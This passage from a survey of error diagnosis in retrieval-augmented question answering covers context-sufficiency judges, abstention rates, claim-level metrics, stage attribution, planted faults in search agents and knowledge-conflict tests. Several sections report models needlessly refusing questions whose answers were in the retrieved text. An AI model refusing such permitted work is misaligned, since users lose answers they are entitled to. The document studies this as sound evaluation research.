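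In other cases, the reader got more from the text than the judge's assessment reflected. One question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context describes this as a video game and includes the fact that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse in cartoons, but the reader has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. Another question asks how many cyclists have won all three major women's stage races in the same year. The context lists the races and their winners, but finding the answer takes more steps than the definition allows. A correct answer to either question could come largely from the documents.

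Two more kinds involve memory. The model may have learned the whole answer in training, or it may have combined the text with a fact it learned there. For example, one question is which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model has to supply the role from memory. In the last kind, one of the two judges made a mistake, either mislabelling the context or accepting a wrong answer.

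The paper gives different impressions of how much the model's knowledge from training explains. The main text describes it as only part of the explanation, since right answers remained after the team removed questions that the model could answer without documents. A note beside the examples suggests that this knowledge mostly explains the 35–62%. The paper doesn't give counts for each kind of right answer, so the question remains open.

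### When memory fills the gap

In the *Claudine's Return* case, the reader gave a right answer that the text alone doesn't support, which raises the question of whether it made an error. It did well by the standard of Joren and colleagues, who describe an ideal reader as one that answers correctly when the context and what the model already knows are together enough, and otherwise abstains.

A stricter rule comes from von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*. The reader succeeds only if it answers correctly after a successful search or abstains after a failed one, so a right answer from memory after a failed search counts as a failure. Their version of the accounting formula separates abstentions from false answers:

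accuracy = s × (1 − q₁) × t₁ + (1 − s) × (1 − q₀) × t₀

Here q₁ and q₀ are the reader's abstention rates after successful and failed searches, and t₁ and t₀ are its accuracy when it does answer. The team tested 27 combinations of dataset, retriever and reader. On Natural Questions with embedding-based retrieval, three readers had almost the same accuracy:

| Reader | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Abstained after a failed search | Followed the strict rule |
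|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 23.9% | 2.8% | 73.3% | 3.9% | 16.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.2% | 25.6% | 50.2% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 24.3% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 51.3% | 49.6% |

Qwen would give users far fewer false answers than Apertus, although their accuracy differs by less than half a point. Exact-match scoring inflates the "wrong" column. For each reader, between 32% and 42% of right answers came after a failed search, and the strict rule counts all of these answers as failures.

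That rule suits a legal or medical system whose users must be able to check every answer against a document. It is misleading for diagnosing errors, because it would lead a developer to try to fix a reader that gave the right answer. Right answers on insufficient context are best grouped separately. The text doesn't fully support them, so they can't be counted as grounded, even if the reader used part of it.

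### How labelling errors move the split

A judge that is right 93% of the time can still distort the results badly if insufficient contexts are rare. The next table applies the error rates from the 115 hand-labelled cases to system B, assuming that mislabelling is independent of whether the reader answered correctly.

| Labels | Contexts called insufficient | Accuracy on those contexts | Share of errors assigned to retrieval |
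|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10.0% | 24% | 19% |
| Gemini judge | 15.1% | 39% | 23% |
| String matching | 30.5% | 53% | 36% |

The Gemini judge mislabels only about 6% of sufficient contexts as insufficient. But system B has nine times as many sufficient contexts as insufficient ones, so over a third of the contexts the judge labels insufficient are actually sufficient. These errors raise the reader's apparent accuracy on insufficient contexts from 24% to 39%. In system A, where half the contexts are insufficient, the same judge would raise it only from 30% to 34%.

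Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, found this effect in real search results. They tested the common shortcut of treating a context as insufficient if it contains none of the documents labelled as evidence. In one case, a user asks why glucose meters don't detect other sugars. The retriever returned a passage explaining that the meter relies on an enzyme specific to glucose. The benchmark lists that passage as irrelevant, so the shortcut counts a correct answer as a reader error and a refusal as the right response.

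Four retrievers fetched contexts for 858 questions from multi-turn conversations, and an open model, phi-4, judged whether each context contained the answer. The precision column leaves out contexts that contained only part of the answer.

| Retriever's nDCG at 10 | Contexts with no labelled evidence | Of those, share that contained the answer | Precision of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 72% | 28% | 0.68 |
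| 0.44 | 35% | 45% | 0.44 |
| 0.55 | 23% | 68% | 0.18 |
| 0.59 | 18% | 72% | 0.10 |

With the best retriever, only one in ten of the contexts that the shortcut classified as insufficient was actually insufficient. Claude Opus 5.5 checked a sample without seeing the labels and estimated this share at about one in five, with the same steep decline as retrieval improved. On a second benchmark, where human annotators had labeled the evidence, precision fell from 0.72 to 0.50.

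Answers from Qwen3-4B, a small reader model, support the new labels. With three of the retrievers, it correctly answered 62–67% of the questions whose contexts the shortcut had wrongly labeled insufficient, compared with 23–30% of those whose contexts phi-4 also labeled insufficient. Without documents, it got 1% right, but this is weak evidence about its memory because it followed an instruction to abstain in 99% of cases.

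Kochergin and Konovalov then listed 258 comparisons that a study of abstention might report. Replacing the shortcut with phi-4's labels changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of them. The same problem may affect the results from von Däniken and colleagues, who counted a search as successful only if it returned every labelled document. Some answers from searches that failed this test may have had good support in unlabelled text.

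The Musique figure of 55.4% also looks doubtful. Joren and colleagues used the answerable part of the dataset, where the supplied passages should include the evidence. They cut each context to 6,000 tokens, but allowing 10,000 made almost no difference. In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) later ran the same kind of judge with GPT-4o. They made insufficient contexts by removing the supporting passages, and dropped questions GPT-4o could answer from memory so that the judge couldn't fill gaps with its own knowledge. The judge was right in 84% of the HotpotQA cases but only 65% of those from the answerable part of Musique. If Gemini had similar trouble with long chains of reasoning, many of the "insufficient" Musique contexts were sufficient, and the right answers produced with them need no special explanation.

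Some disagreements about sufficiency have no correct answer. One context in Jain and Garimella's tests lists stress among the occupational hazards that teachers face. Their method judged this sufficient to answer a question about what teachers are at high risk for, but the benchmark labeled it insufficient because its makers had deleted a sentence about burnout. When Jain and Garimella told their model to reject inferences and require an explicit match, accuracy on that benchmark rose from 58% to 90%. A stricter definition of "sufficient" attributes more errors to the retriever and fewer to the reader, even when the system hasn't changed.

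A judge can also label the same passage differently from one run to the next. One model saw a passage that credited Metallica's 2004 earnings to the band's tour. For a question about the tour's takings, it labeled the passage sufficient in one run and insufficient in another. A judge may rely on its memory instead of the text, so the *S2G-RAG* (2026) prompt requires the label "insufficient" whenever the text doesn't clearly support an answer, even if the judge knows the answer from training.

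### Results with newer models

In later tests, models also often answered without enough text, but the rates varied widely. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gave 12 open models 300 sufficient and 300 insufficient contexts and told them to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. They still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the insufficient cases, depending on the model. Larger models did not reliably decline more often. Qwen3-8B answered 61.3% of the insufficient cases, compared with 53.7% for Qwen3-0.6B.

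Models that refused more often when the retrieved text was insufficient also tended to refuse questions they could have answered. Qwen3-14B answered only 40.7% of questions with insufficient text but refused 27.0% of those with sufficient text, while the much smaller SmolLM2-135M answered nearly everything. The answer rates count all answers, including correct ones from memory.

*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often larger commercial models declined to answer although the retrieved text contained the information. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 25.9% of cases, GPT-5 in 6.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4.6%. Claude was also among the best at abstaining when it should, and it caught every contradiction between sources. Under the accounting formula, its needless refusals would count as reader errors, as would other models' false answers, although the refusals do less harm. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues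 (2026) likewise report in *RefusalBench* that even frontier models struggle to refuse selectively when the context is flawed.

How researchers create insufficient contexts affects these results. Chen, Hua and Xiao show that pairing a passage with an unrelated question makes the test far too easy. Counting shared words identified the answerable question 99% of the time, but only 57% of the time when the unanswerable question was about the same passage. Deleting a needed fact can leave the context sufficient, because it may still contain another path to the answer. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) could check this exactly, since its contexts are lists of linked facts. On two datasets, deleting one fact left no path to any answer in only 41% and 44% of cases. In those cases, seven open models still answered 17–51% of the questions on one dataset and 2–26% on the other.

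### Using sufficiency to decide when to answer

The simplest use of the labels is to refuse whenever the context is insufficient. System A would then answer 50 of every 100 questions, 45 of them correctly. Accuracy among the answers given would rise from 60% to 90%, but the user would lose 15 right answers along with 35 wrong ones. In system B, accuracy would rise only from 60% to 64%, because most of its errors occur when the context is sufficient.

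Joren and colleagues' selective-answering method keeps some of those right answers by considering the reader's confidence as well. For Gemini and GPT, they asked the model for its two most likely answers and a probability for each. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and had the model judge repeatedly whether those answers were correct. FLAMe labeled whether the retrieved text was sufficient. A logistic regression then used a weighted sum of the confidence and sufficiency signals to estimate the probability that the answer was wrong. The system abstains when that probability is above a threshold, which the developer can set lower for medical questions than for casual ones.

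Adding the sufficiency label to confidence raised the share of given answers that were right by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with using confidence alone. The gain was more than 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions where its confidence was highest, and more than 5% for Gemini when it answered about 70% of them. On Musique, the regression gave the label no weight for Gemma. Joren and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's low accuracy there, which left little for the label to add. Their use of FLAMe may also have contributed. They split each context into 1,600-token pieces and labelled it sufficient only if at least one piece was sufficient by itself, which misses contexts where the necessary facts are in different pieces.

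Training the reader to abstain worked less well. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Musique examples. For 20% of the examples, all of which had insufficient context, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". The model's abstention rate nevertheless fell from 53.6% to 38.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 26.8% to 36.2%.

A separate check can also run before the reader, so that the system can search again instead of generating an answer it will discard. Chen, Hua and Xiao built one from three small components that test whether the text covers each part of the question, whether any passage contains an answer, and whether the passages together are sufficient. The check scored the sufficient version of a case above the insufficient version in 84% of pairs, compared with 78% for a frontier model acting as judge. It took 36.5 milliseconds per question.

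## Labelling each error by the stage that caused it

A long answer can contain both correct and incorrect sentences, so several tools analyze a finished run and attribute each wrong claim or wrong answer to a stage of the system.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

RAGAS and ARES, two evaluation tools from 2023, score whether the retrieved text is relevant to the question, whether it supports the answer, and whether the answer addresses the question. These scores don't require a reference answer, so a developer can compute them on live questions. But a false date copied from a retrieved page can score well on all three.

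*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison with a reference answer. A language model first splits the system's answer and the reference answer into claims, short statements that can be checked one at a time. It then checks each claim in the system's answer against the reference and the retrieved passages, and each claim in the reference against the system's answer and the passages, to see which of those texts entail it. A passage counts as relevant if it entails at least one reference claim.

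Suppose, in an invented example, that a user asks for a short history of the Tarn Street Bridge. The reference answer has four claims: the council approved the bridge in 1927, it opened in 1932, it is made of steel, and it replaced a ferry. The retriever returns two passages. One is the archive page, which gives the opening date and mentions the ferry and the mayor who cut the ribbon. The other is the 1928 notice about bids. The system's answer makes five claims:

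| Claim in the answer | In the reference? | In the passages? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932 | yes | yes, archive page | right and supported |
| The mayor cut the ribbon | no | yes, archive page | relevant noise |
| Bids opened in March 1928 | no | yes, notice | irrelevant noise |
| It is made of steel | yes | no | self-knowledge |
| It cost £90,000 | no | no | hallucination |

The program turns these labels into scores. In the table, a claim is "right" if the reference entails it and "wrong" otherwise.

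| Metric | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | right answer claims / all answer claims | 2/5 |
| Recall | reference claims found in the answer / all reference claims | 2/4 |
| Claim recall | reference claims found in the passages / all reference claims | 2/4 |
| Context precision | relevant passages / all passages | 1/2 |
| Faithfulness | answer claims found in the passages / all answer claims | 3/5 |
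| Context utilization | reference claims found in both passages and answer / reference claims found in the passages | 1/2 |
| Relevant noise sensitivity | wrong claims found in a relevant passage / all answer claims | 1/5 |
| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | wrong claims found in an irrelevant passage / all answer claims | 1/5 |
| Hallucination | wrong claims found in no passage / all answer claims | 1/5 |
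| Self-knowledge | right claims found in no passage / all answer claims | 1/5 |

Precision and recall describe the whole system, claim recall and context precision describe the retriever, and the other six metrics describe the reader. All of them measure whether text supports a claim, not whether the reader used that text to produce it, so a correct claim from the reader's memory still counts towards faithfulness and context utilization if a retrieved passage also contains it.

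Ru and colleagues tested two retrievers with four readers on 4,162 questions in ten domains. With the stronger retriever, an embedding model, and GPT-4 as the reader, about 38% of the claims in the answers were wrong. Wrong claims that came from relevant passages made up 28.9% of all claims, and those from irrelevant passages made up 3.5%. The remaining wrong claims, about one in seven (5.7% of all claims), were counted as invented because they had no source in the retrieved text.

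Most of the omissions also appear to come from the reader. The retriever missed 16.5% of the reference claims. GPT-4 used 60.4% of the reference claims that were retrieved, so it left out about a third of all reference claims even though they were in its prompt.

Both results probably overstate the reader's faults. The mayor did cut the ribbon in the example, but the claim counts as wrong because the reference doesn't mention it. Ru and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics don't distinguish a claim that contradicts the reference from one that goes beyond it. The 28.9% therefore mixes misreadings with harmless extra details. Omissions are also judged against the reference. For most of the question sets, GPT-4 had expanded short human answers into long ones, so a reader that gives a brief but adequate answer will seem to have ignored its documents.

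Comparisons between two systems are safer because the same references apply to both. Replacing BM25 with the embedding model raised claim recall from 74.0% to 83.5%. GPT-4's hallucination rate fell from 8.7% to 5.7%, but its relevant noise sensitivity rose from 26.2% to 28.9%. F1, which combines precision and recall, rose only from 50.3 to 52.7.

### How well the claim scores match human ratings

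To check the scores, Ru and colleagues had two annotators compare each of 280 pairs of answers on a five-step scale for correctness, completeness and overall quality. RAGChecker's F1 had a correlation of 0.62 with the overall ratings, compared with 0.70 between the two annotators. The best RAGAS score, which measures the answer's similarity to the reference, had a correlation of 0.48. The faithfulness scores from RAGAS and ARES had correlations of only 0.08 and 0.09. Those two scores may still measure support accurately, but support is a poor predictor of which of two answers people will prefer.

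The agreement figures have two weaknesses. Annotators saw GPT-4 critiques comparing each answer with the reference, which may have made their ratings more similar to each other and to any score based on the same reference. More importantly, the test covers only precision, recall and F1. Nobody rated whether a wrong claim came from a relevant passage, an irrelevant one or neither, so the test doesn't validate the scores a developer would use for diagnosis.

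Those scores depend most on the accuracy of the entailment check. On a separate benchmark, the checking model was right 78% of the time with accurate reference text and 72% with noisy text, which is what search usually returns. In the main experiment, it marked 88% to 96% of claims as supported, so it can't have wrongly rejected many. If it was also wrong about a quarter of the time there, it made most of its mistakes by accepting unsupported claims, and the true hallucination rates were higher than reported.

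RAGChecker remains in use. *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025), for example, uses it to compare pipelines.

### Sorting wrong answers into stages

Claim scores group every step before the reader into one retriever, so they don't show a developer which step to change. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) defines 16 types of error in four stages: chunking (cutting documents into passages), retrieval, reranking and generation.

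In one chunking error, the retriever missed the passage that explains why the Philippines has so many typhoons, because after chunking the passage referred to the Philippines only as "the country". In a reranking error, the retriever found the passage with one defendant's sentence, but the reranker dropped it, so the reader could not compare that sentence with the other one. The eight generation errors include failing to abstain, misreading a passage and getting a sum wrong.

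Leung and colleagues ran a pipeline with Llama 3 8B as the reader on DragonBall, a set of questions about finance, law and medicine. They examined 406 answers that a model judge had marked wrong and confirmed 377 as errors. They labelled each error themselves with the earliest stage that had gone wrong, because annotators need to know what each stage does. They report no agreement rate between annotators.

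Their automatic method works backwards through the pipeline:

1. If more than half of the needed passages reached the reader, it blames generation. It also does so if no passage contains the answer, since the reader should then have abstained.
2. Otherwise, if the reranker discarded a needed passage that the retriever had found, it blames reranking.
3. Otherwise, a language model lists the main concepts in the question. If fewer than 80% of them appear in the needed passages, the method blames chunking.
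4. In all remaining cases, it blames retrieval.

The method chose the same stage as the human annotators for 57.8% of the errors. Giving a model all the information at once and asking it for the error type matched the annotators' stage for 41.1%. Working forwards from chunking matched it for 47.5%, but never correctly identified a chunking error.

The published counts give 76% agreement between the automatic method and people on the narrower question of whether an error came from the reader or an earlier stage. But people assigned 75% of errors to earlier stages, so always choosing "earlier stage" would have done almost as well. The automatic method is more useful than that rule because it found 62 of the 93 generation errors. It also labeled 60 earlier-stage errors as generation errors, so its "generation" label was right only about half the time. The method's first step probably explains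 many of these mistakes. If a question needs three passages and only two reach the reader, the method labels the result a generation error even though the third passage was missing.

The next table shows how the shares vary with the labeller and the questions. CLAPnq contains natural questions about Wikipedia.

| Errors and labels | Chunking | Retrieval | Reranking | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
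| DragonBall English, 377 errors, human labels | 20% | 43% | 12% | 25% |
| The same 377, automatic labels | 22% | 34% | 12% | 32% |
| DragonBall English, all 832, automatic | 29% | 31% | 7% | 33% |
| DragonBall Chinese, 1,284, automatic | 15% | 25% | 31% | 29% |
| CLAPnq, 1,222, automatic | 0% | 22% | 2% | 76% |

CLAPnq has no chunking errors because its makers already divided the documents into self-contained passages. Labelling mistakes alone probably don't explain the large difference in generation errors between CLAPnq and DragonBall. They could explain smaller differences, since the share of errors labelled as retrieval errors differs by 9 points between the human and automatic labels for the same 377 errors.

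A better test of such labels is whether acting on them reduces errors. Leung and colleagues changed the chunking so that cuts fell between sentences, and passed more passages to the reader. Errors on DragonBall English fell from 832 to 534. Those labelled as chunking, retrieval or reranking fell from 560 to 246, while those labelled as generation rose from 272 to 288. This is what we would expect if the labels were correct. But passing more passages to the reader also makes the method more likely to label an error as generation, so the drop in total errors is the stronger evidence. Many developers would also have tried both changes without any labels.

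### Evidence lost on the way to the prompt

Retrieved evidence can also be lost between the reranker and the reader, because the length limit keeps it out of the final prompt. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* calls this packing failure. The gap between surfaced and previewed evidence in Pi-Serini, a search agent, is a similar loss.

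The study used 500 questions, each written about one paragraph of Wikipedia, and varied the number of passages retrieved. The table averages over several passage sizes.

| Passages retrieved | Right paragraph found | Answer text in prompt | F1 | Tokens in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 0.510 | 242 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 0.540 | 341 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 0.474 | 425 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 0.426 | 470 |

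Answer quality peaked at three passages, although the prompt contained the answer more often with four or five. The study suggests that extra text distracted the reader or that the program cut prompts short. The second explanation seems more likely because the program cut off input at 512 tokens and the question came after the passages, so some long prompts may have lost part of the question. With three passages of 120 tokens each, the prompt contained the answer in 76.6% of cases and the reader gave an exact match in 49.6%. With five, the figures were 81.8% and 19.6%. The reader was also a small, old model, FLAN-T5-base, so the peak at three is not a guide for current systems.

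Packing seems to have caused few of the errors. The study's packing failure rate counts every question whose answer text is absent from the prompt, including those where the retriever never found the right paragraph. Subtracting the retrieval failures leaves a gap of 3 to 4 points. The gap was already 2.7 points with two passages, when the prompts were well below the limit. In those cases the retriever had probably found the right paragraph but the wrong piece of it.

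The study also measured how many answers were lost before any search, when documents were split into fixed-length pieces and very short pieces were discarded. Of the 500 answers, 23 were missing from the collection with 80-token pieces and 3 with 140-token pieces. Unless developers check which answers remain after splitting, these errors will look like retriever errors.

### One measured split and what it depends on

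Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025), in *FAIR-RAG*, reviewed 200 errors made by a system that searches up to three times. After each search, a language model decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, the system writes new queries for what is missing. A language model sorted the errors and human experts checked its labels:

| Stage | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | 32.5% |
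| Generation | 31.0% |
| Judging whether the evidence is sufficient | 24.5% |
| Splitting the question, rewriting queries and filtering | 12.0% |

The share of these failures attributed to the reader depends on how we classify the third row. In some of those cases, the model wrongly decided that it had enough evidence and stopped searching. The final prompt then lacked a needed fact, which makes the failure a retrieval miss, even though it happened because a language model misjudged a text. Counting the whole row as reading failures raises their share from 31% to 55.5%.

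The main cause of errors in the retrieval row was that the collection did not contain the information, which no retriever can fix. The split also varied by dataset. On TriviaQA, which asks for single and often obscure facts, retrieval accounted for 47% of errors. On the three datasets with multi-step questions, misjudged evidence accounted for 28% to 32%. The review covered about 50 errors from each dataset, so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 13 or 14 points.

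These shares assign each error one cause, but an error can have two. If answering a question requires both the approval date and the opening date of the bridge, the retriever may miss the first while the reader misreads the second. Labelling by the earliest fault assigns this error to retrieval, yet fixing the retriever alone would leave the answer wrong. The shares can therefore overstate how many errors fixing one stage would correct. Leung and colleagues note that their error types often occur together. When they had a model classify each of the 832 DragonBall errors ten times, it chose the same type all ten times for only 388.

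### Why the first visible fault can mislead

In a search with several steps, a bad result at one step leads to a bad query at the next, so the most obvious fault may be a consequence of an earlier one. This is a reason to look for the earliest fault, although that fault may have done no harm, since agents can recover from mistakes.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) labels the errors in each segment of agents' runs. It found at least one error in 97.3% of failed runs. Successful runs also had errors, in 6.3% of their segments, compared with 17.4% in failed runs. Retrieval segments were the most common kind, but only 2.9% of them contained errors. Many failures came from how agents checked, combined and settled on what they had found.

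Two other studies try to exclude harmless faults by labelling only the earliest fault from which the agent could not recover. In *SGR-Bench* (2026), people applied this rule to 176 runs by eight agents. One category covers runs in which the agent found the key intermediate evidence but failed to connect it across steps. Neither "retriever error" nor "reader error" describes this failure well. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failures on BrowseComp to exploration, where the agent never found a reliable direction for its search. On GAIA, another test for agents, the share was about 6%, and more failures occurred when the agent put its answer together.

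This rule is hard to apply because it requires judging whether an agent could still have recovered. That depends on what the agent would have done next, which a transcript of one run doesn't show.

### Planting faults to test the diagnosis

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, tested error-diagnosis methods on errors whose source they knew. They took runs where an agent had answered correctly, planted a fault at the first, second or third step, and let the same agent continue. If the final answer was wrong, they checked whether each method could find the step with the planted fault.

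They planted two kinds of fault. Structural faults were visible in the transcript: empty results, irrelevant documents, false statements or outdated information. Content faults changed one fact in a document that was otherwise relevant. The study tested four methods:

- The coverage rule blames the earliest step whose documents contain too little of the correct final answer.
- A language model reads the transcript and names the step.
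- Single-step repair repeats the search at one step, keeps all the other steps as they were, and checks whether the answer becomes right.
- Repair and rerun also repeats the search at one step, but then lets the agent redo everything after it.

Both repair methods start with the first step and stop as soon as a repair works. The table shows how often each method identified the right step.

| Fault and method | Planted at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
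|---|---|---|---|
| Structural: coverage rule | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Structural: language model | 26% | 25% | 43% |
| Structural: single-step repair | 51% | 25% | 48% |
| Content: coverage rule | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Content: language model | 43% | 49% | 57% |
| Content: single-step repair | 88% | 59% | not tested |
| Content: repair and rerun | 92% | 14% | not tested |

The coverage rule's 91% does not show that it can diagnose errors. The rule assigned 96% of the structural failures to the first step, because early steps in a chain rarely contain the final answer even when they succeed. A rule that always chose the first step would have scored 100% on first-step faults and 0% on second-step and third-step faults. On structural faults at the second step, the language model and single-step repair were each right a quarter of the time, less often than a random choice among three steps.

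Repair and rerun scores low at the second step because repairing the first step makes the agent redo the second, this time with clean documents. The answer often becomes right, so the method labels the first step as the cause of the error.

In one case, the methods assigned the same error to three different steps. The agent had to name the president of the country that set up a truth commission with Satyo Husodo's birth country. It first found Indonesia, East Timor and Francisco Guterres correctly, in that order. Pothuru and colleagues then replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the second step's documents, and the agent's final answer was that the president's name was not in the documents. The coverage rule and repair and rerun assigned the error to the first step, the language model assigned it to the third, and only single-step repair assigned it to the second.

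The experiment also shows that visible faults are often harmless. The agent still answered correctly after 82% to 84% of the structural faults. It recovered from about 70% of content faults at the first two steps, but from only 27% at the third. A search of those transcripts for the first fault would therefore have found one in many runs that ended in a correct answer.

Pothuru and colleagues state several limits. The structural results cover one agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, on three-step Musique questions, with 43, 36 and 21 failed runs at the three steps. Mostly different questions failed at each step, so the rows don't show how the same error becomes harder to trace. For content faults at the second step, the difference between the language model and single-step repair (49% and 59% of 51 runs) could be due to chance. The repair methods could test only two steps in the content runs, which is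 why the table has no result for the third. The team ran no control in which the agent resumed without a planted fault, so some failures may not have been caused by the fault.

The collection itself stayed clean, so the agent could find the true fact by searching again, whereas a false page in a real archive would still be there at the next search. Every method except the agent's own continuation diagnosed errors using the correct answer, which a developer doesn't have for live questions.

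## Changing the documents to see whether the answer follows

A reader that scores well on unaltered documents may be answering from its training instead of the documents. Altering a document tests this directly. Suppose a researcher changes the date on the archive page for the Tarn Street Bridge from 1932 to 1941. If the reader still answers "1932", the altered page did not determine its answer. If it answers "1941", it almost certainly used the page, because nothing else was likely to produce that date.

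A reader that keeps its old answer may have ignored the page, or it may have processed the new date and rejected it as implausible. Either way, the page did not determine the answer. An answer of "1930" would be harder to interpret, because the edit may have made the passage confusing, and a model's answers can vary from run to run.

### Swapping one name for another

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated this kind of edit, known as entity substitution. Their program selects questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or place, then replaces every mention of that answer in the passage with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. In their example, the question is whom the United States fought in World War I, and the passage describes the declaration of war on Germany in April 1917. The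 program changes "Germany" to "Taiwan". A reader that uses the passage should now answer "Taiwan", but the model still answered "Germany".

They tested only questions that the reader had answered correctly with the original passage, and measured how often it kept its remembered answer:

memorization ratio = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the reader gives the original answer after the edit, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute. Suppose a reader gives the original answer to 20 of 100 questions, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30. Its ratio is 20 / (20 + 50), or 29%. The formula excludes the other 30 answers, so a reader that gave the original answer to 2 questions, the substitute to 5 and something else to 93 would have the same ratio.

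The readers were versions of T5, a 2019 Google model, that the team trained to answer questions from a passage. Those trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and kept the original answer up to 20% of the time. Those trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, kept the original answer up to 75% of the time.

Some of the failures came from the editing itself. Longpre and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced answers with other names for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". These passages did not contradict what the model had learned, yet the reader gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. Automatic edits also damage some passages. People judged 84% of the passages with substituted answers fluent, compared with 98% of the originals.

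The ratio depended strongly on whether the reader had seen the answer in training. For one reader it was 29.5% on training questions but 1.5% on new questions whose answers never appeared in the training set. A low ratio can therefore mean that the reader had no answer to remember. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about questions with the lowest ratios. A better test uses only questions that the reader can answer without documents. Selecting questions it answered correctly with the original passage isn't enough, because it may have got those answers from the passage.

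Larger readers gave the memorized answer more often. The ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion, both on questions from the training set and on new questions with familiar answers. Readers trained with a weaker retriever, which supplied less relevant passages, also relied more on memorized answers, even though the edited passage contained the substitute answer. A poor retriever used in training can therefore cause reader errors even after a better one replaces it.

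Adding edited passages to the training data largely removed this behavior, reducing the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered NewsQA questions, which the reader had not trained on, rose from 21.4% to 25.8%.

A year later, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that a reader trained with several passages at once relied much less on memory. Its memorization ratio was below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA. The 2020 RAG system, which processes passages separately and then combines the probabilities, gave answers from memory far more often. Reliance on memory also rose when fewer of the retrieved passages contained the answer. The high ratios from 2021 therefore partly reflect training with a single passage, and are weak evidence of how a modern reader treats a prompt containing many documents.

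### False, incomplete and contradictory documents

Later tests use language models to rewrite whole passages, which produces more natural text than swapping names. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models from 2024 and earlier on about 4,900 problems built this way. Some passages lack the fact needed to answer the question, some prompts contain two contradictory documents, and some passages support a falsehood. In one false passage, wood is magnetic and early shipbuilders made use of this. The passage supports "wood is magnetic" as the answer to why a tree branch floats on water.

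Without any passage, GPT-4o gave the true answer to 96.3% of these science questions. With the false passages, it gave the false answer to 47.5%. These two figures use opposite answer keys, though Ming and colleagues describe the change as a sharp decline in performance. On at least 43.8% of the questions, then, GPT-4o gave the true answer from memory and switched to the false one after reading the passage, which is strong evidence that it used the passage. On roughly half of the questions, it did not give the answer the passage supported, although the prompt instructed it to use only the information provided.

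When the necessary fact was missing, every model scored 13.6 to 68.4 points lower than with the original passages. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, fell from 75.8% to 7.4% because it almost never followed the instruction to reply "unknown". Results on contradictory documents varied more between model families. The GPT-4 models reported the conflict 89% of the time on average, and the Phi-3 models less than 6%.

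Adding the instruction to report conflicts lowered accuracy on prompts with ordinary, consistent passages, from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

These models are now old, but the test is still used. *Thomson* (2026), on the continual training of language models, uses the parts of the test with missing facts and contradictory documents. In legal work, case files may likewise be incomplete and retrieved documents may disagree. The paper leaves out the part that rewards a model for agreeing with a false passage.

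The most recent large test is PFaithBench, from October 2026. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues gave 39 open-weight models each question twice, once with a sufficient passage and once with the key fact in that passage removed, replaced or blurred. Because the question stays the same, a difference between the two answers can't be due to question difficulty. The researchers told the models to answer only from the passage and otherwise to say "I don't know".

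One part of the benchmark also pairs a true passage with a false one for the same question. The last column of the table is 100% minus the reported shares of answers that followed a passage and of abstentions.

| Model | Right with true passage | Followed false passage | Abstained with false passage | Other answer with false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.5% | 42.1% | 13.3% | 44.6% |
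| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning off | 88.4% | 47.4% | 12.9% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning on | 89.6% | 54.2% | 4.1% | 41.7% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 82.7% | 40.6% | 27.1% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.4% | 34.5% | 13.8% | 51.7% |

With true passages, these models answered wrongly only 5% to 7% of the time, so the much larger shares in the last column probably consist mainly of remembered facts. If so, most of these models would score over 85% as readers of ordinary documents while taking perhaps only half of their answers from the text.

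That estimate is probably too low for ordinary questions. The false passages come from *Context-DPO* (2024), which uses popular Wikipedia subjects so that models will remember the true facts well. The passages also mix false statements with accurate descriptions, so the text may sometimes have supported an answer other than the intended one. All 39 models have open weights, so the figures may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

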